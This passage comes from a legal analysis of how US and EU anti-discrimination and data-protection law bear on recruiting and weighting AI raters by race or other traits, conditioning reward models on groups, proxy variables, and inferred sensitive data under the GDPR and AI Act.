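*Ricci* creates a problem in areas where agencies have abandoned disparate impact, because a lender that corrects a model by race can hardly argue that it was avoiding disparate-impact liability if the law no longer recognises that liability. This suggests that the recent changes make deliberate correction riskier as well as less necessary, though that is an inference from the two rules and not a settled point.

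Recruiting employees by race is legally risky even when the job is to represent a group. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin in the rare cases where the job truly needs it, but it has no such exception for race. The closest precedent is probably *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999), in which a telemarketing company working on election campaigns matched callers to voters by race and gave each group its own script. A federal appeals court held the company liable under section 1981 without proof that it was hostile to Black people. Assigning Black raters to judge replies for Black users would be uncomfortably similar.

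Section 1981 extends the risk to freelancers. In 2024 the appeals court that had decided *Ferrill* found that the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, had probably violated the statute by running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court treated the contest as a contract, and paid rating work reserved for one race looks like a contract too. Pollsters and medical researchers have long recruited participants by racial quota, and it is unclear how far section 1981 limits this. It is much safer for a company to advertise widely in communities where it lacks raters, while leaving the work open to everyone, than to reserve the work for one race.

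It is less clear how discrimination law applies to giving some raters' judgements extra weight. Suppose a company pays all raters equally but counts each Black rater's judgements twice. No rater has lost a job or any pay, so a white rater would have trouble identifying the harm, as would a minority rater whose votes were discounted by training on pooled ratings. Whether a court would find a violation is conjecture. A claim would be much stronger if the company tied pay, bonuses or future work to the weights.

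Conditioning on a group raises a separate problem because it applies the group's tendencies to individuals. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles pension plan that took larger contributions from women because women live longer on average. The Court ruled that this generalisation, though true, could not justify charging an individual woman more, since many women don't outlive the average man. An employer who scored a female applicant's answers with a reward model conditioned on "woman" would face the same objection, however accurate the model was about women in general.

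In credit, the CFPB's commentary allows a statistical scoring system to use age as a variable under certain conditions, but no other prohibited trait. A score that takes race as an input plainly breaks this rule. It is less clear how a court would treat Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses the trait in training and then assigns everyone the same value for it when scoring. For-profit lenders also can't use race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes meant to help disadvantaged people.

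### Experience as a lawful substitute for race

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It binds public bodies through the Constitution and recipients of federal funds through Title VI, so it doesn't directly govern private developers who receive no federal funds. A federally funded laboratory that selects or weights participants by race should take the ruling seriously. But Title VI mostly excludes employment unless the main purpose of the funding is to provide jobs, so raters the laboratory hires would usually need to rely on other statutes.

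The Court rejected the assumption that students of a given race share a characteristic viewpoint. Treating one rater as a sample of a group relies on the same assumption. The Court also found the racial categories imprecise. But it allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided that they treat the applicant as an individual. By analogy, a developer could ask every rater about experience of online abuse and give more weight to those who have it, whatever their race. The evidence on lived experience also supports this approach.

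The Court also warned that institutions may not do indirectly what they can't do directly. A question about abuse is lawful if the developer wants to know about abuse, but suspect if the developer picked it to raise the share of Black raters. Federal guidance from July 2025 went further and listed "lived experience" requirements among possible unlawful proxies when employers use them to evaluate race. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that the same guidance advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, yet the Justice Department dropped liability for that impact a few months later.

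The CFPB takes a similar position. Its commentary still bans neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait, which is the intentional account of proxies. The ban does not cover a reward model that has learned to use a survey answer because the answer predicts race, if nobody intended this.

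A developer might then discover that the survey answer is a proxy for race and keep it for its accuracy. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, although 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. It held that discriminatory intent under the Constitution means acting because a policy will disadvantage a group, not merely in spite of that effect. The developer can say that it acted in spite of the effect. A challenger can reply that the accuracy comes from the answer's link with race, so the developer is knowingly using race. Neither side has a settled precedent for a trained model, and a record of the audit would become evidence in the dispute.

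### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes it easier to challenge a proxy. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The complainant does not have to prove intent. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality applies this rule to employment, education, housing, and goods and services available to the public.

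A public chatbot is arguably such a service. If its default settings gave Roma users markedly worse help, they could argue that the developer must justify the difference. The developer could answer that it follows the majority of raters because it has no information about the individual user. The court would then ask whether a less harmful default was feasible. Applying the law this way is conjecture, but unlike most US claims, the claim wouldn't require the chatbot to have affected anyone's job or home.

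Protection also varies by trait. EU law bans sex discrimination in goods and services, with an exception for the content of media and advertising. The directive on religion, age, disability and sexual orientation covers only employment. A religious user who receives only secular replies about grief would therefore have to rely on national law, which in some countries extends beyond employment.

EU law can also protect people outside the group that a proxy tracks. The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ had placed meters in a mostly Roma district at least six metres up, too high for customers to read, while meters in other districts were at about head height. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. In the survey example, 30 members of the second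 group get predictions that mostly reflect the first group's habits. If the model's use of the answer disadvantaged the first group because of its ethnicity, those 30 might also be able to complain.

EU law also restricts preferring raters by ethnicity, but its exceptions are wider. Member states may allow it where ethnic origin is a genuine and proportionate requirement of the job, whereas Title VII has no such exception for race. Member states may also permit measures that compensate for disadvantage. In sex discrimination cases, the Court of Justice has accepted a preference between equally qualified candidates if the employer still considers each person individually, but has rejected automatic priority. A rule that gave one group a fixed share of rating jobs would be vulnerable to challenge as automatic priority.

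### Sensitive data that a model infers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply before any disparity appears. It bans processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation or certain other traits, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban does not cover data on sex or age.

The ban also covers some inferences. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. It held that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

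A value profile that describes a rater as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade" is therefore very likely sensitive data, even though a language model guessed it from ratings. The same goes for a note that a user is religious, inferred from a message about prayer. A rater's learned vector is less clearly sensitive data. It may contain information about religion that nobody has extracted, and the rulings don't settle how easy the inference has to be. European law thus gives developers a reason to ask raters about their traits, as the PRISM study did, rather than infer them. Paid raters can give explicit consent to a question about religion, although regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

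The GDPR also makes it harder to check for proxies, since an audit for religion needs data on religion. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as limiting access to the data and deleting it afterwards. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit, but not chatbots in general. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. Without such an exception, a developer checking whether rating histories reveal raters' religion will usually need the raters' explicit consent, and the audit will miss those who refuse.
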